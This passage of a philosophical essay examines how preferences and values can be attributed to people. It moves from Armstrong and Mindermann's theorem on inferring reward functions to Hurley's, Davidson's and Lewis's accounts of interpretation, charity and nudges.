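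Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also conjecture that the sensible account is considerably longer than the strange ones, and they give three arguments for this. The first is that human error is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to specify the size of every such effect. The second is that judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. People disagree about which of Allais's gambles it is rational to choose, and some change their minds after hearing an argument, so an account that settles such questions must contain information that isn't in the behaviour. The third is that philosophers and economists have long searched, without success, for a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

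These arguments are weaker than they look. The sensible account can be extremely complicated and still be the shortest way to generate Ruth's behaviour, because her behaviour is extremely complicated too. It can also be the shortest even if it contains information that her behaviour doesn't reveal. Similarly, a recipe may be the shortest description of a cake even though it specifies when to add the eggs, which nobody can tell from the finished cake.

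A comparison with physics makes the objection clearer. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. Given the list, this theory takes only a few more words to state. We still rely on simplicity in physics because we expect the real laws and starting conditions to be the shortest way to generate the list. If they are, the list theory has to include them and then add something. Similarly, if Ruth's real wants and way of planning are the shortest way to generate her policy, every strange account built from the policy will be slightly longer.

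This objection leaves in place the no-free-lunch theorem and the argument that strange accounts are nearly as short as possible. It challenges only the conjecture that the sensible account is much longer. Nobody has proved that conjecture, so simplicity may favour the strange accounts less than Armstrong and Mindermann suggest.

There are two reasons not to expect too much from simplicity, though. First, the shortest program that generates Ruth's behaviour might simulate her brain cell by cell, with no part that we could call a planner or a reward function. Someone would still have to divide the program into those parts, and it isn't obvious that simplicity would determine where. Second, the reversed account is still a problem. Removing a pointless double negation from a physical theory shortens the theory without changing what it implies about the world. But "take the lowest" isn't "take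 the highest" with something added, so there may be nothing for the razor to remove.

A better reply to the reversed account is that it doesn't describe a different person. We might say that if some state of Ruth's makes her go and get cake, it is a desire for cake, whatever sign an interpreter puts in front of it. Lewis's principle of Rationalization has much the same effect, because it requires Karl's desires to give him good reasons for what he does. This reply is persuasive, but it relies on a view about what desires are, which we can't derive from simplicity and fit. It must also allow that people sometimes defeat their own wishes, as Ruth may do if she really wants salad on the days when she gives in and has cake.

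### Looking inside the person

Another response to the theorem is that interpreters have more than behaviour to go on. Lewis's interpreter also knows what the parts of Karl's body are doing. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss this kind of evidence in an appendix, using a poker game as an example. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Two reward functions, exact opposites in this hand, could explain her call. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

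Now suppose we can read the procedure in Alice's head. It might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance is above a half, in which case she apparently wants the money. Or it might estimate her chance from Bob's manner and call if it is below a half, in which case she apparently wants Bob to win. We can draw either conclusion only if the part we have labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and finding that out is itself a problem of interpretation.

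*Learning human preferences* develops this point by distinguishing between knowing what a system does, knowing its internal structure, and knowing what its parts mean. Suppose we have a complete diagram of a mind, with boxes and arrows but no labels. If we label one box "beliefs" and another "preferences", we might be able to swap the labels without changing any arrows. We could also shrink both boxes until they only pass information along, and call everything else the "action selector". That would be simpler than drawing the boundaries in sensible places, and it is nearly the same as saying that Ruth has no preferences and simply takes cake. A reader's comment on the post raises the possibility that no box corresponds to preferences, because onlookers infer preferences from the whole system.

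The post's remedy is to add assumptions about beliefs and preferences, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, or that a red face and shouting are signs of anger. With such assumptions, evidence about Ruth's brain could be very useful. If her brain responded to the sight of salad as it does to other things she misses, that would be evidence that she wants salad. But we would already need to know that this response accompanies wanting.

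### Recent results on unknown errors

Researchers who try to infer preferences in practice usually reject a different premise of the theorem, that any planner is possible. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) accepts that the problem can't be solved without further assumptions and looks for weak ones. Requiring a simple planner isn't enough, since the reversed account would still predict people's behaviour perfectly.

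The assumptions have to be accurate as well. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes simulations in which a program treated systematically irrational people as rational apart from random noise. The program sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. With a correct model of their errors, a program could learn more from irrational people than from perfectly rational ones. For example, if Ruth always takes the option she prefers, her choices show that she prefers cake but not by how much. But if she chooses noisily, and we know that the odds of her taking cake are *e* raised to the power of its advantage in value, we can work out that advantage from how often she takes it. If she takes cake 73% of the time, its advantage is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

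The most recent work still depends on such assumptions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods from economics and machine learning that treat people as maximising their expected reward over time, with some influences on each choice hidden from the observer. Even this strong assumption about the planner doesn't identify the reward function. For example, an observer can fit a person's choices perfectly by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This is close to the account on which Ruth prefers whatever she does, and it fails when her circumstances change. Suppose she goes to a café only because her bus stops outside. The observer will treat going to the café as rewarding in itself, and will expect her to keep going after the bus stop has moved.

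Rawat and Rust describe several ways to fill the gap. One is to assume we know the reward of one action in each situation, which they warn is "far from innocuous". Another is to watch the same person in two environments where her actions have sufficiently different effects. This identifies her rewards up to a constant, but only because we have already assumed she is trying to get more reward rather than less.

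Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. They first assume only that the person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do well at picking the best option for her by copying her previous choice. But no method can guarantee a good estimate of how much she values each option, because someone who soon settles on cake may like it slightly more than salad or vastly more.

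They then assume that the person chooses noisily, in the way that made Ruth's 73% informative, and that her estimates of the rewards approach the truth quickly enough. The observer can now recover the rewards themselves from how often she takes each option, if he also knows their sum. In both cases, the assumption that she gets better at pursuing what she wants, not the observations, rules out the possibility that she always defeats her own wishes.

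### Does the missing assumption have to be about value?

Armstrong and Mindermann say that interpreters need *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about the planner or the reward function that observation alone can't supply. They compare their theorem to Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is misleading if it suggests that we have to know what is good. Whether Ruth wants salad is a question about Ruth, and she may want it even if it isn't worth wanting. We can favour the account on which she loves cake by assuming only that people usually like what they repeatedly choose when nothing stands in their way. This assumption is about people and implies nothing about the value of cake.

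Armstrong and Mindermann's explanation of how people interpret each other doesn't require objective value either. People often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational, although the theorem applies to humans as much as to machines. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation. These could be expectations about common desires and mistakes, which people could share even if none of those desires were for something good.

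Assuming that people want what is good could even make an interpreter's mistakes worse. If salad is better for Ruth than the cake she keeps eating, this assumption favours the interpretation that she wants salad but keeps acting against that wish. Some people do this, but whether Ruth does depends on things like whether she regrets the cake afterwards, not just on whether salad is good for her.

Limiting which distinctions an interpreter may use would not be enough either. All three accounts of Ruth's lunch use the same distinction, between cake and salad, and nobody would want to forbid it. We could exclude the account that approves of whatever she does by forbidding reward functions that treat every situation as unique. But to decide whether Ruth loves cake, wants salad or wants nothing, we would still need a view about how people go wrong. Such a view wouldn't tell us which distinctions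 to use, because Armstrong and Mindermann take the list of situations and actions as given. Even if we knew exactly what mistakes Ruth makes, we would still have to decide whether cake when salad is on offer is the same alternative as cake when soup is on offer.

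## Hurley's case for distinctions grounded in human nature and value

In *Natural Reasons* (1989; paperback 1992), Susan Hurley argues that cake when salad is also on offer and cake when soup is also on offer are different alternatives only if a human being could have reason to care about the difference. Davidson called the book "a brilliant, comprehensive and persuasive defence of the objectivity of values". Hurley makes a strong case that attributing preferences requires some limits on distinctions, but her defence of objective values also depends on showing that those limits are values, which is much harder.

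### The argument in steps

Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, follows the argument through the book's early chapters. In numbered steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. We can say what someone prefers only if some attributions are correct and their rivals are not.
2. If every distinction is eligible, endlessly many coherent sets of preferences fit whatever the person does.
3. Some distinctions must therefore be ineligible.
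4. We can't use the coherence axioms to find out which, because they apply only once we know which alternatives are the same.
5. We can't use the person's own preferences either, because we need limits on distinctions before we can attribute any preferences to her. Asking her only moves the problem, since she has to interpret herself.
6. The limits must therefore be substantive. They concern what people prefer, and not just how their preferences fit together.
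7. Human nature, both biological and social, provides substantive limits.
8. A theory of human nature that can do this is partly a theory of what is good for human beings. The limits are therefore objective values.

The first four steps restate the emptiness problem. Hurley's example is someone whose preferences among apples, oranges and pears seem circular, but who may have been choosing an "apple-in-the-presence-of-bananas".

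Before turning to human nature, Hurley considers whether preferences could supply the limits after all. An *extended preference* is a preference between whole lives, each including the tastes of the person who lives it. Someone might prefer being Ruth, with Ruth's love of cake, to being her guest, with the guest's indifference to it. Since the lives being compared include every way in which people differ, no difference remains to make people rank them differently. One might hope to take the limits from the single ranking they all share.

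Hurley replies that these "featureless bare egos" would have no basis for drawing one distinction instead of another. Beesley suggests that if they rank life A above life B, they may prefer happiness to misery, but they may equally prefer "schmappiness", which is happiness on every day of a life except the 2,011th. Removing everything that makes people differ also removes whatever made happiness the obvious thing for them to care about.

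Hurley concludes that we should stop at a human being, before we reach a bare ego. A theory of human nature will include "something like a theory of primary goods", goods that people need whatever else they want. Avoiding pain is good for creatures like us, so an exception for pain is an eligible part of a preference for a long life, while an exception for people born on a Monday is not.

### Amal's morning

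Nissan-Rozen, in *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy*, uses a woman called Amal to show why asking people doesn't solve the problem. At 9.00 a.m., Amal chooses coffee over beer. A few minutes later, she chooses beer over wine. At 11.35, she chooses wine over coffee. An observer, Ogg, wants to know whether her preferences are intransitive. They are if the hour makes no difference to what she is choosing. If it does make a difference, she may simply prefer coffee to wine at nine o'clock and wine to coffee shortly before noon. (Nissan-Rozen asks whether beer at the two times is the same alternative, but nobody offers Amal beer at 11.35, so only a distinction within coffee or wine can break the circle.)

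Ogg can ask Amal whether the hour matters to her, though she may not know at once. If she says it does, her choices were consistent. If she says it doesn't, they were inconsistent, and she may want to change one of them.

Amal may be trying to discover something or making a decision. If she is trying to discover something, she is in the same position as Ogg, except that the person she is trying to interpret is herself, and she can make mistakes just as he can. If she is making a decision, she can't be mistaken, but she can make any choices rational by deciding that whatever differed between them mattered. It is also hard to see why she would need to reflect if she can make her answer true just by giving it.

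Neither account seems right by itself. If Amal says, after careful thought, that coffee first thing means more to her than coffee just before lunch, it would be very odd for Ogg to tell her that she is wrong. But while she is thinking, she seems to be looking for information and trying to get the answer right. Hurley holds that she is both discovering and deciding, and calls the process "self-interpretation and self-determination". Hurley therefore treats Ogg's problem and Amal's as one, though his might seem to be about method in social science and hers about how to live. Both are looking for the interpretation that makes the best sense of Amal.

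### What Hurley means by an ethic

Amal is looking for part of what Hurley calls an *ethic*. An ethic is a theory of practical rationality, not a moral code in the usual sense, and it covers which distinctions are eligible and how a person's different reasons bear on each other. The right ethic, in Hurley's words, "best displays as coherent the relationships among specific reasons for action".

Suppose Amal's reasons include staying alert for work, which ends at eleven, and enjoying a drink with friends. The theory that alertness matters until she finishes work and company matters afterwards explains why she has coffee at nine and wine at 11.35. It also explains why she chose beer over wine at nine, since beer is weaker. We can also use it to work out what she has reason to drink on a day off.

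"Coherent" has to mean more than "consistent" here, since menu labels would make any choices consistent. The theory about work is better because it connects her choices to reasons she also has elsewhere in her life.

Amal's thinking can change which theory is best, because the theory has to cover what she wants to care about as well as what she already cares about. Suppose she notices that she saves coffee for the early morning, realises that she likes her days to have a structure, and decides that she wants to live that way. Her decision is a new fact about her, so a theory on which the hour matters now fits her better. There may have been no complete answer to find until she looked. But her decision is only one fact among many, and if she goes on drinking whatever is nearest at any time of day, that theory explains very little about her.

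If Amal decides at noon that the hour matters, it is hard to see how that decision could make her choices at nine consistent. Hurley's view is more plausible if the decision affects only what Amal prefers from then on. Ogg could then conclude that her preferences were muddled in the morning but consistent by the afternoon.

Hurley gives self-determination a special place in her theory of human nature and suggests that it may be "one of the distinguishing features of persons". If she is right, it matters to human beings to work out for themselves what matters to them.

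### Being wrong about one's own distinctions

If the right ethic depends on more than a person's opinion of herself, she can be wrong about which distinctions matter to her. Nissan-Rozen's example is Bella, who is about to get married and may sign a prenuptial agreement, a contract about how the couple would divide their property if they divorced. Suppose that she signs if signing is the default, meaning that the agreement applies unless she opts out, but doesn't sign if the default is the ordinary law of the state. There are at least two interpretations of her:

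- Bella cares what the default is. She ranks signing by default first, then not signing, then signing when she would have to opt in. These preferences are consistent.
- Bella doesn't care what the default is. She prefers signing to not signing in one case and not signing to signing in the other, although she regards the difference between the cases as irrelevant. These preferences are inconsistent.

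Bella may favour the first interpretation because it is more flattering, but other facts about her may support the second. Suppose she also keeps the default settings on her phone and her pension, and admits that she doesn't care which settings are the default. If psychologists find that the same mechanism explains all these cases, the best interpretation is that she is inconsistent about the agreement. But if she generally avoids bringing the law into her love life, the first interpretation is better, since she takes no legal step when she leaves a default alone.

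Other people may know more about this than Bella does. Psychologists know how defaults affect people. Her partner knows his own reasons for wanting or not wanting an agreement, and some of her reasons depend on his. Hurley describes relying on others in this way as "a cognitive division of labor".

We were reluctant to correct Amal only because she had thought carefully, not because she, unlike Bella, can't be mistaken about herself. Bella may be flattering herself, or she may not know about the psychologists' findings. This explanation works only if we can say what counts as thinking carefully without defining it as whatever leads to the right answer. Hurley goes some way towards this by listing things that spoil people's thinking, including self-deception, wishful thinking, propaganda and advertising.

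### Are the limits values?

Even if Hurley is right about all this, eligible distinctions may not mark differences in value. Human nature could limit what people can care about without making any of it worth caring about. Step 7 would then be true and step 8 false.

Beesley looks for a substitute for value. He first considers Lewis's measure of simplicity, but sets it aside because a preference that is easy to understand can have a very long physical definition. His example is someone who wants to sleep although she isn't tired, because she has to fly to Australia at five in the morning to give a talk.

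Beesley then suggests that eligibility may be *brute*, meaning that it has no deeper explanation. Perhaps creatures we can interpret simply draw some distinctions and not others, just as creatures that can speak may have certain grammatical habits. No one thinks we need to explain those habits by the value of a particular word order.

One objection is that we would need a mysterious ability to recognise which distinctions are eligible. Beesley replies that Hurley's account requires people to recognise value, an ability she explains as part of having a mind that the world has shaped. He thinks we could explain the recognition of eligible distinctions in a similar way.

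Hurley raises a more serious objection, that people draw many distinctions in evaluative terms. We can attribute to someone a preference for brave acts over cowardly ones, and we seem unable to say what this preference is for without using the idea of value. Beesley replies that "brave" may have a descriptive part that makes the distinction eligible and an evaluative part that doesn't affect its eligibility. To account for a preference for good outcomes over bad ones, he borrows Hurley's own view that we should explain general concepts like goodness by more specific ones like kindness and justice, which also have descriptive parts.

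McDowell would deny that we can always separate the two parts. But even if he is right, it follows only that an interpreter has to understand what people see in bravery. A historian can understand honour among duellists well enough to know which insults will lead to a duel, and still think that honour isn't worth dying for. Beesley's proposal doesn't explain why we care about pain and not about Mondays, but biology could.

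Hurley's conclusion is also more modest than the phrase "objective values" may suggest. She denies that preferences are prior to and independent of values, but she also rejects the "Platonistic claim that values are prior to and independent of preferences". What is good for human beings depends partly on what they are disposed to choose. Such values are objective for Ruth because they apply to her whether or not she cares about them, but they still depend partly on what people in general care about.

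These distinctions can also change over time. According to Nissan-Rozen, Hurley's notion of human nature includes social constraints and can change when social structures do. Nobody could care about the default for prenuptial agreements before such agreements existed. "Eaten on a Tuesday" seemed an absurd way to make Ruth's choices among apples consistent, but it would be an obvious one in a town that fasts on Tuesdays. This makes Hurley's view a better account of attribution, because an interpreter can use distinctions not found in biology or physics.

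It also makes step 8 harder to defend. Some people have cared intensely about the caste of the person who cooked their food. An interpreter who ignored caste would misunderstand them, but it doesn't follow that caste is worth caring about.

In a passage quoted in Lillehammer's *Davidson on Value and Objectivity*, Hurley replies that her evaluative constraints apply "at the level of pro tanto intelligibility, not correctness", where *pro tanto* means "as far as it goes". We can make some sense of the diner who asks about caste because we recognise purity as something people value, even if we think he is wrong about what is pure or should give more weight to the cook's dignity. Hurley assumes only that we are right to describe his problem in terms of values. This is a plausible condition on understanding people, but it doesn't establish which of their concerns are justified.

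Hurley also has to allow for people who draw unnatural distinctions, because if nobody could draw them, rationality would forbid nothing. But an interpreter has to be able to describe these people too. Beesley allows for this by applying the limits to a person's preferences as a whole. We can attribute a few strange preferences to Ruth as long as most of her preferences are familiar. Ineligible distinctions are then unlikely and need special evidence, but an interpreter may sometimes have to use them.

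### The circle between value and preference

Hurley's account looks circular, because we need to know what is good for people to know what they prefer, and vice versa. Hurley accepts that preference and value depend on each other. She adds that interpreters have "the brute input of activity to be interpreted", so what people do can rule out some pairs of theories about preference and value.

Two unknowns can depend on each other and still have definite values. If *x* = 2*y* and *y* = *x* − 3, then *x* is 6 and *y* is 3. But if *x* = 2*y* and *y* = *x*/2, then *x* could be any number, because the second equation only repeats the first.

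Hurley needs the three constraints of preference, value and behaviour to narrow down the possible interpretations, as the first pair of equations narrows down the possible solutions, but it isn't clear that they do. Suppose an interpreter claims that everyone wants to be warm until 2040 and cold afterwards, and that this is also what is good for human beings. His theory of preference agrees with his theory of value, and both fit everything that anyone has done so far. Hurley can't exclude his theories by appealing to human nature, because human nature is what he has misdescribed. She has to argue that nobody could make sense of people with such strange concepts.

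### Deep moral disagreement

Hurley makes such an argument when she replies to another objection, that people disagree too deeply about morality for values to be objective. Reviewing her book in the *London Review of Books*, Scheffler notes that people who doubt the objectivity of ethics have always pointed to differences between cultures, which modern travel and communications have made impossible to ignore. Scientific beliefs seem to vary much less.

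Scheffler says that subjectivism, the view that values are just a matter of what people prefer, also attracts people because it seems tolerant. He thinks this is confused, since anyone who recommends subjectivism for its tolerance is treating tolerance as more than a personal preference. This is a good reply, but it doesn't explain why moral disagreement is so widespread.

Hurley, like Davidson, thinks that people can disagree only if they share concepts. Suppose Ruth thinks it unfair that daughters do all the washing up, while her mother thinks it fair. To call this a disagreement about fairness, we need some reason to think that both women mean fairness by "fair". Their agreement about many other cases would give us one, for example if both think it unfair to give one child two slices of cake and the other none. If the things Ruth's mother called "fair" had nothing recognisable in common,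 we would conclude that she meant something else by the word.

People whose values had nothing in common with ours would therefore not be disagreeing with us. Hurley thinks we couldn't even understand them as having beliefs. She writes that we "lose grip on the very idea of a conceptual scheme" before we reach a radically different set of concepts.

This is also her best reply to the interpreter with strange ideas about 2040. We can define a strange concept in terms of ordinary ones, and Beesley allows that we could attribute it to someone in a special context, such as a group of philosophers playing a game with quaddition. But we couldn't understand people whose concepts were all like this. The reply is less effective against an interpreter who uses just one strange concept, though it still puts the burden on him to show why people's behaviour supports attributing that concept to them.

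Hurley has a good argument that moral disagreement can't be total. But people can share a concept that applies to nothing. Early chemists could disagree about how much *phlogiston* a material contained, even though phlogiston, the substance they thought burning things gave off, doesn't exist. Beesley considers whether bravery and fairness also apply to nothing, and decides against this view because it would imply that people are wrong too often. He is probably right to presume that they aren't, but Hurley needs an argument rather than a presumption.

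Lillehammer raises a similar problem for Davidson, and mentions Hurley's account as a more comprehensive one of the same kind. He grants Davidson's theory of the mind for the sake of argument, and thinks it implies that people who fully understood each other would agree on some comparatively basic values. But there may still be no determinate truth about an indefinite range of further questions, including typical moral ones. If Hurley's argument has the same limit, it may establish that avoiding pain is good without settling anything about the washing up.

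Dogramaci (2021) is more optimistic, and argues that, on some of the most influential theories of what gives our thoughts their content, moral disagreement can't support scepticism. Gilbert Harman and Sharon Street have argued from disagreement to relativism, using a principle that attributes as many true beliefs to people as certain constraints allow. Robert Williams has tried to show that moral disagreement exists, using a principle that attributes as much rationality to people as possible. Dogramaci criticises these arguments to defend the commonsense view that there are moral truths. If the defence succeeds, Hurley doesn't have to worry about disagreement, but she still needs a positive reason to accept step 8.

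### Defaults and painted flies

How alternatives are individuated also matters for public policy. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) recommend that governments use *nudges*, changes in how people encounter a choice that predictably affect what they do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their economic incentives. They also define a nudge as something that affects ordinary people but that a perfectly rational person would ignore, and they think the two definitions cover the same cases.

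Nissan-Rozen points out that this is true only if everything that could influence a perfectly rational person is part of the options, and everything else is part of the surroundings. Suppose the government makes signing a prenuptial agreement the default. Bella can still marry with or without an agreement, but if signing by default and signing by opting in are different alternatives, the government has replaced the second with the first. They are different if a perfectly rational person could care about the default without being irrational, even if she doesn't actually care about it.

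If every distinction is eligible, a rational person could care about any change in the surroundings. Every supposed nudge would then remove an option, so by the first definition there would be no nudges. Thaler and Sunstein therefore need to limit which distinctions are eligible, as decision theorists do.

In a famous nudge, Schiphol airport painted a small black fly on each urinal to improve men's aim. Nissan-Rozen borrows an objection from Evan Selinger and Kyle Powys Whyte (2010) that a rational man could strongly prefer not to urinate on the image of a living creature. If so, the airport took away an alternative, a urinal without a picture.

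On Hurley's view, we need to know about both human nature and the particular traveller. Some religious traditions object to images of living things, so a scruple about them is an intelligible human concern. But the distinction affects a traveller's options only if the best theory of him includes that scruple. The airport removed an option for a man who has the scruple when it put a picture of a fly in the urinal, but it changed only the surroundings for a man whose thoughts and habits show no sign of it. If we asked only whether the picture makes the urinal worse, we would have to give the same answer for both men. The answers differ because of what each man is like, so value matters less here than Hurley's conclusion suggests.

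Nissan-Rozen admits that governments can't interpret every traveller or every bride in this way. A doctor deciding how to present a treatment to one patient may sometimes be able to. Nissan-Rozen mainly uses Hurley's view to ask how governments should decide about nudges in general.

### Who decides what Bella cares about?

If Bella can be wrong about which distinctions matter to her, other people may claim to know better. An official might hear her say that she minds what the default is, dismiss this as a bias, and choose the default that he thinks she would really prefer. Hurley's view seems to encourage this, because it implies that Bella's opinion alone doesn't settle the question.

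Nissan-Rozen replies that self-determination matters to Bella, and that her own thinking helps make an interpretation of her correct. If she takes no part, the official's interpretation "is bound to be the wrong one". This is slightly too strong, since the official might guess what she would have concluded. But if she hasn't thought about the question yet, there may be no complete answer for his guess to match. Even if he guessed well, he would also have ignored something that matters to her.

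This reply relies on Hurley's conception of autonomy. Philosophers such as Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin hold that a person is autonomous if her desires about what to desire govern her ordinary desires. Hurley thinks that this privileges one set of desires without justification. On her view, autonomy depends on how people arrive at their preferences, and they exercise it by working out which distinctions matter. They wouldn't need to do this if their preferences could never be irrational, so autonomy requires the possibility of irrationality. A nudge can therefore support autonomy if it gets people to think. For example, a compulsory cooling-off period before a large purchase may do this.

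The painted flies are harder to defend in this way, because they work on men who aren't deliberating about them. Nissan-Rozen would have citizens deliberate beforehand, in a public debate about which nudges to use. Experts would have a privileged position on questions within their own fields, but they couldn't be the only participants. For example, psychologists could tell the public that people tend to stay with defaults out of inertia, but they would have no special authority on whether couples should sign prenuptial agreements. This proposal follows Hurley's advice about institutions. She thinks we can often tell that a belief comes from wishful thinking or propaganda even if we don't know whether it is true, and that we should give authority to procedures that avoid relying on such beliefs.

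A public debate protects Bella less well than her own deliberation would, because the majority may choose a default that suits most couples but not her. Hurley accepts that autonomy comes in degrees and that people may sometimes give up some of it for other things, such as welfare. She also thinks that people exercise their autonomy partly by deciding how much of it to give up. But if the public makes that decision, Bella may be outvoted on that too.

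## Interpretive charity: whose values, or whose psychology?

Anyone who interprets Bella, including an official who thinks he knows what she really cares about, has to fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions about what people are like or what is worth wanting. The usual assumption is charity, the principle that an interpretation should make a person's attitudes reasonable or intelligible. But an attitude can be intelligible without being reasonable, and versions of charity differ over which they require.

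### Emil and the milk

Ruth's neighbour Emil pours a jug of fresh milk down the sink whenever a hearse passes his house. On other days he drinks milk happily. He grew up in a village where everyone said a death nearby taints milk, and he was drinking milk when his mother's coffin left the house. He has since spent thirty years in a town where people drink milk after funerals and stay well. He never talks about pouring the milk away.

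An interpreter can make Emil consistent by distinguishing milk after a hearse from other milk, but at least three explanations of why the difference matters to him fit the facts:

- He thinks the milk is tainted, and he doesn't want to be ill.
- He thinks the milk is harmless, and pours it away to honour the dead.
- He thinks the milk is harmless and that pouring it away honours nobody, but hearses make milk disgust him.

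Davidson would have us interpret Emil as largely right by our own standards, in his values as well as his beliefs. We need only agree with him about enough to "give point to our differences". This slightly favours the second explanation, which gives him a value that most of us share and no false belief about milk. The support is slight because Davidson applies charity to a person's attitudes as a whole, and one silly belief about milk among thousands of sensible ones would still leave Emil largely right.

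Richard Grandy's "Reference, Meaning, and Belief" (1973) proposed an alternative, the principle of humanity. Under this principle, the interpreter looks for attitudes connected to each other and to the world much as ours are. Grandy imagines Paul arriving at a party and saying that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The only man with a martini is a philosopher, but he is out of sight in the garden. Paul can see another man, who is not a philosopher, drinking water from a martini glass. Grandy would credit Paul with an explicable mistake about the man he can see, not a true belief about the man he can't. By this standard, Emil may well think the milk is tainted, since people often keep childhood beliefs despite the evidence. He may equally be disgusted, since one terrible morning can put someone off a food for life. Neither explanation gives him a good reason to waste milk, but the principle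 doesn't require one.

Lewis asks what we would believe and desire in Emil's place. More exactly, there should be one method of learning from evidence that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Emil's evidence to roughly his. There should also be one set of basic values that would produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Emil's desires given his beliefs. The match is only rough because training affects people too. Emil may or may not have learned to like raw eel.

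We would also pour the milk away if we thought it was tainted, so on the first explanation, Emil has familiar values. It is less clear that we would still think it was tainted after thirty years. Lewis tells us to attribute the errors that we "would have made, or should have made" with Emil's evidence and training, but the errors we would have made may differ from those we should have made. Perhaps most of us would have kept the belief out of habit, although we should have given it up.

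Robert Williams's account of charity relies on what people should think and do. In the version in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), the correct interpretation is the one on which the person responds best to reasons. Thirty years of harmless milk gave Emil a strong reason to drop his childhood belief, so this version counts against the first explanation. It favours the second over the third if honouring the dead is a better reason for pouring milk away than disgust.

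### From shared values to objective ones

Davidson thinks that his version of charity shows values to be objective. With some help from Lillehammer, who reconstructs the argument, we can set it out like this:

1. People have beliefs and desires with definite contents.
2. An attitude has a definite content only if an interpreter could work it out from what the person does and from what in the world she is responding to.
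3. To work out what someone believes, the interpreter must find her mostly consistent and, in the plainest cases, take her beliefs to be about whatever causes them. He will therefore find that she shares most of his plainest beliefs, and that most of these are true.
4. The same goes for desires. He must take her to want much the same things as he would want in response to the same objects.
5. Two people can therefore disagree about some values only if they share many others, along with criteria for applying words like "good".
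6. When people share criteria, there is an answer to the question of who is right. If neither ignorance nor confusion explains a difference between them, it isn't a genuine disagreement.
7. People who understood each other and knew all the non-evaluative facts would therefore agree on basic values, and value judgements are true or false in much the same way as factual ones.

The first problem is at step 4. If rain regularly causes a belief, that belief is about rain, so in plain cases people who have it are right. Their beliefs are true because of how they get their contents, not because other people share them. Water may likewise cause Emil's desire for water, and this causal link helps show what the desire is for. But the link doesn't show that water is good, because water could cause the desire even if it had no value.

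Davidson tries to narrow this gap by connecting desires with judgements. He finds it hard to see how wanting something could be entirely independent of judging it desirable, though he denies any simple connection. If the connection is close, charity tells us to treat people's judgements about what is desirable as mostly correct, but we still need to know by whose standard.

Davidson, in a phrase that Lewis quotes, wants to find the person being interpreted "a lover of the good (all by our own lights, it goes without saying)". If "the good" means whatever the interpreter values, we can accept this principle of charity, but it shows only that the interpreter and the person share values. If it means what really is good, the conclusion follows easily, but nobody who doubts that values are objective has any reason to accept the principle. Lewis takes it in the weaker sense. He imagines someone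 objecting that this is only our opinion, agrees, and asks whether we would do better to go by an opinion we don't hold. He later described a Davidsonian account of mind and value as "intelligible and interesting, but too good to be true".

In *Finding Value in Davidson* (2004), R. H. Myers asks whether an argument against scepticism about values can be modelled on Davidson's argument against scepticism about external things. Davidson's appeal to an all-knowing interpreter is especially hard to copy. He imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and who, like any interpreter, must judge most of our beliefs to be true. Since all the interpreter's own beliefs are true, most of ours must be true as well. A parallel argument about values would need an interpreter who knows everything about what is good, but a sceptic about values doubts that there is anything of this kind to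 know.

Davidson might reply that this objection treats values as extra things in the world. He sympathises with R. M. Hare, who could see no difference between two imagined worlds where people care about exactly the same things but only one contains objective values. Davidson points out that it is objectively true that some things are green, even though greenness depends on more basic physical properties. But this comparison helps him only if our shared criteria for "good" settle as much as our criteria for "green" do.

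Lillehammer gives three reasons to doubt that they do. The criteria may themselves be evaluative. For example, whether you should pay someone a compliment may depend on whether it would do him any good. People also have to extend concepts to new cases, and there is sometimes more than one reasonable way to do so. Finally, competent speakers often disagree about the criteria, as they do with justice. Even if these speakers mean different things by "just", they still have to decide which concept to act on.

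The argument works best for formal values such as consistency and taking all one's evidence into account. Davidson accepts that ideas of fairness, justice and social welfare have no special role in attributing attitudes. But formal values are little help in choosing between explanations of Emil's behaviour. The second and third both make him consistent and neither ignores any evidence, but they differ on what he cares about. *Davidson on the Objectivity of Values and Reasons* reaches a similar verdict, that Davidson's reasoning falls short of a genuine moral realism.

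### Attitudes and the kind a person belongs to

An interpreter who gives up on objective values can still learn a lot about Emil from facts about other people. In a postscript to "Radical Interpretation" in *Philosophical Papers*, Lewis (1983) criticised his original question as too individualistic. He now thought that Karl's attitudes depend on facts about other members of his kind as well as on the physical facts about Karl.

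Lewis compares Karl to a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain state of its hardware stores the number 6099241494 in register 17. We interpret the state this way because of its causes and effects in calculators of that model. If a defect gave the state different causes and effects in one calculator, we would have no reason to connect it with that number by looking at that calculator alone. But Lewis says that the defective calculator does have 6099241494 in register 17, because that is what the state is in the 58C generally.

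According to Elliott, Lewis granted too much to Davidson in the original paper. Lewis thought of beliefs and desires as inner states that cause behaviour, so a completely paralysed person can be in pain if she is in the state that typically plays the role of pain in other people. Similarly, Karl may want fame even if the best interpretation of Karl alone would not include that desire. He only has to be in a state that counts as a desire for fame under the best interpretation of his kind. Lewis assesses an interpretation by how well it does across the whole kind, including how its members might have been.

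Rotten food puts nearly everyone in a state that makes them gag and push their plates away. Suppose scientists find that a passing hearse puts Emil in the same state, but that its only effect on him is to make him calmly empty a jug of milk. On Lewis's view, Emil's state is still disgust. We can conclude this without asking whether milk is any worse after a hearse has passed.

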